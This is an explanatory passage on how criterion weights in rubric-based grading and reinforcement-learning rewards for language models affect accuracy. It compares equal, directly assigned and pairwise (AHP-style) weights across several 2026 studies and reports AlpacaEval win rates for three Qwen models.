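When all criteria have equal weight, several minor ones can outweigh an important one. Suppose a rubric for naming the capital of France has three criteria: the right city, a heading and a friendly closing. A wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing meets two criteria, so it scores higher than a plain correct answer, which meets one. Duplicate criteria have a similar effect, because a point listed three times has three times the weight. In a rubric set that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reweighted for a test, 11.3% of the criteria were duplicates and only 13.5% were critical.

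Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, measured the effect of the weights alone by keeping the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed. They tried equal weights, weights that a language model assigned directly, and weights from pairwise comparisons. In the pairwise method, the model sees every pair of criteria in both orders and picks the more important one each time. A program then computes the weights, with a target of giving the chosen criterion a fixed multiple of the other's weight. This is a version of AHP, a pairwise method from decision analysis, but the model doesn't have to rate how much more important one criterion is than another.

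With a multiple of 3, the right city in the example gets a weight of 0.6 and the two extras get 0.2 each, so the correct answer scores 0.6 and the other scores 0.4. With a multiple of 2, the two answers tie.

On six benchmarks, the researchers checked how often each set of weights picked the better of two answers. Pairwise weights did so 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights. Weights that the model assigned directly ranged from 0.9 points worse than equal weights to 0.8 points better. The researchers chose the multiple separately for each benchmark, which may make their method look slightly better than it is, although accuracy was stable for multiples of 2 and above.

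They then used the rubric scores as rewards to train three models. The table shows how often each model's answers won on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, after a correction for length:

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Direct weights, averaged over several attempts | Pairwise weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.7% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 36.2% | 37.7% |
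| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 45.1% | 46.4% |

For all three models, switching from equal to pairwise weights improved performance at least as much as training with equal weights had. Asking a model for weights several times and averaging its answers achieved more than half of that extra gain. The weights made less difference on some other benchmarks.

Two other studies found that weights hardly mattered. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, compared weights that a judge model generated for each task with one fixed set for all tasks. Safety scores differed by 0.1 to 3.0 points across three models, slightly in favour of the fixed set. When Gursahaney and colleagues put the supervisors' weights into the grading system, its average deviation from human grades fell from 11.18% to 10.85% at best, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Pairs of human supervisors deviated from each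 other by only 4.44%, so most of the system's error must come from how it judges each criterion.

These results are compatible because Yang and colleagues made their large gains by replacing equal weights with weights that reflect importance, while the other two studies compared two sets of weights already chosen with importance in mind. Schoemaker and Waid's 1982 comparison of weighting methods showed the same pattern.
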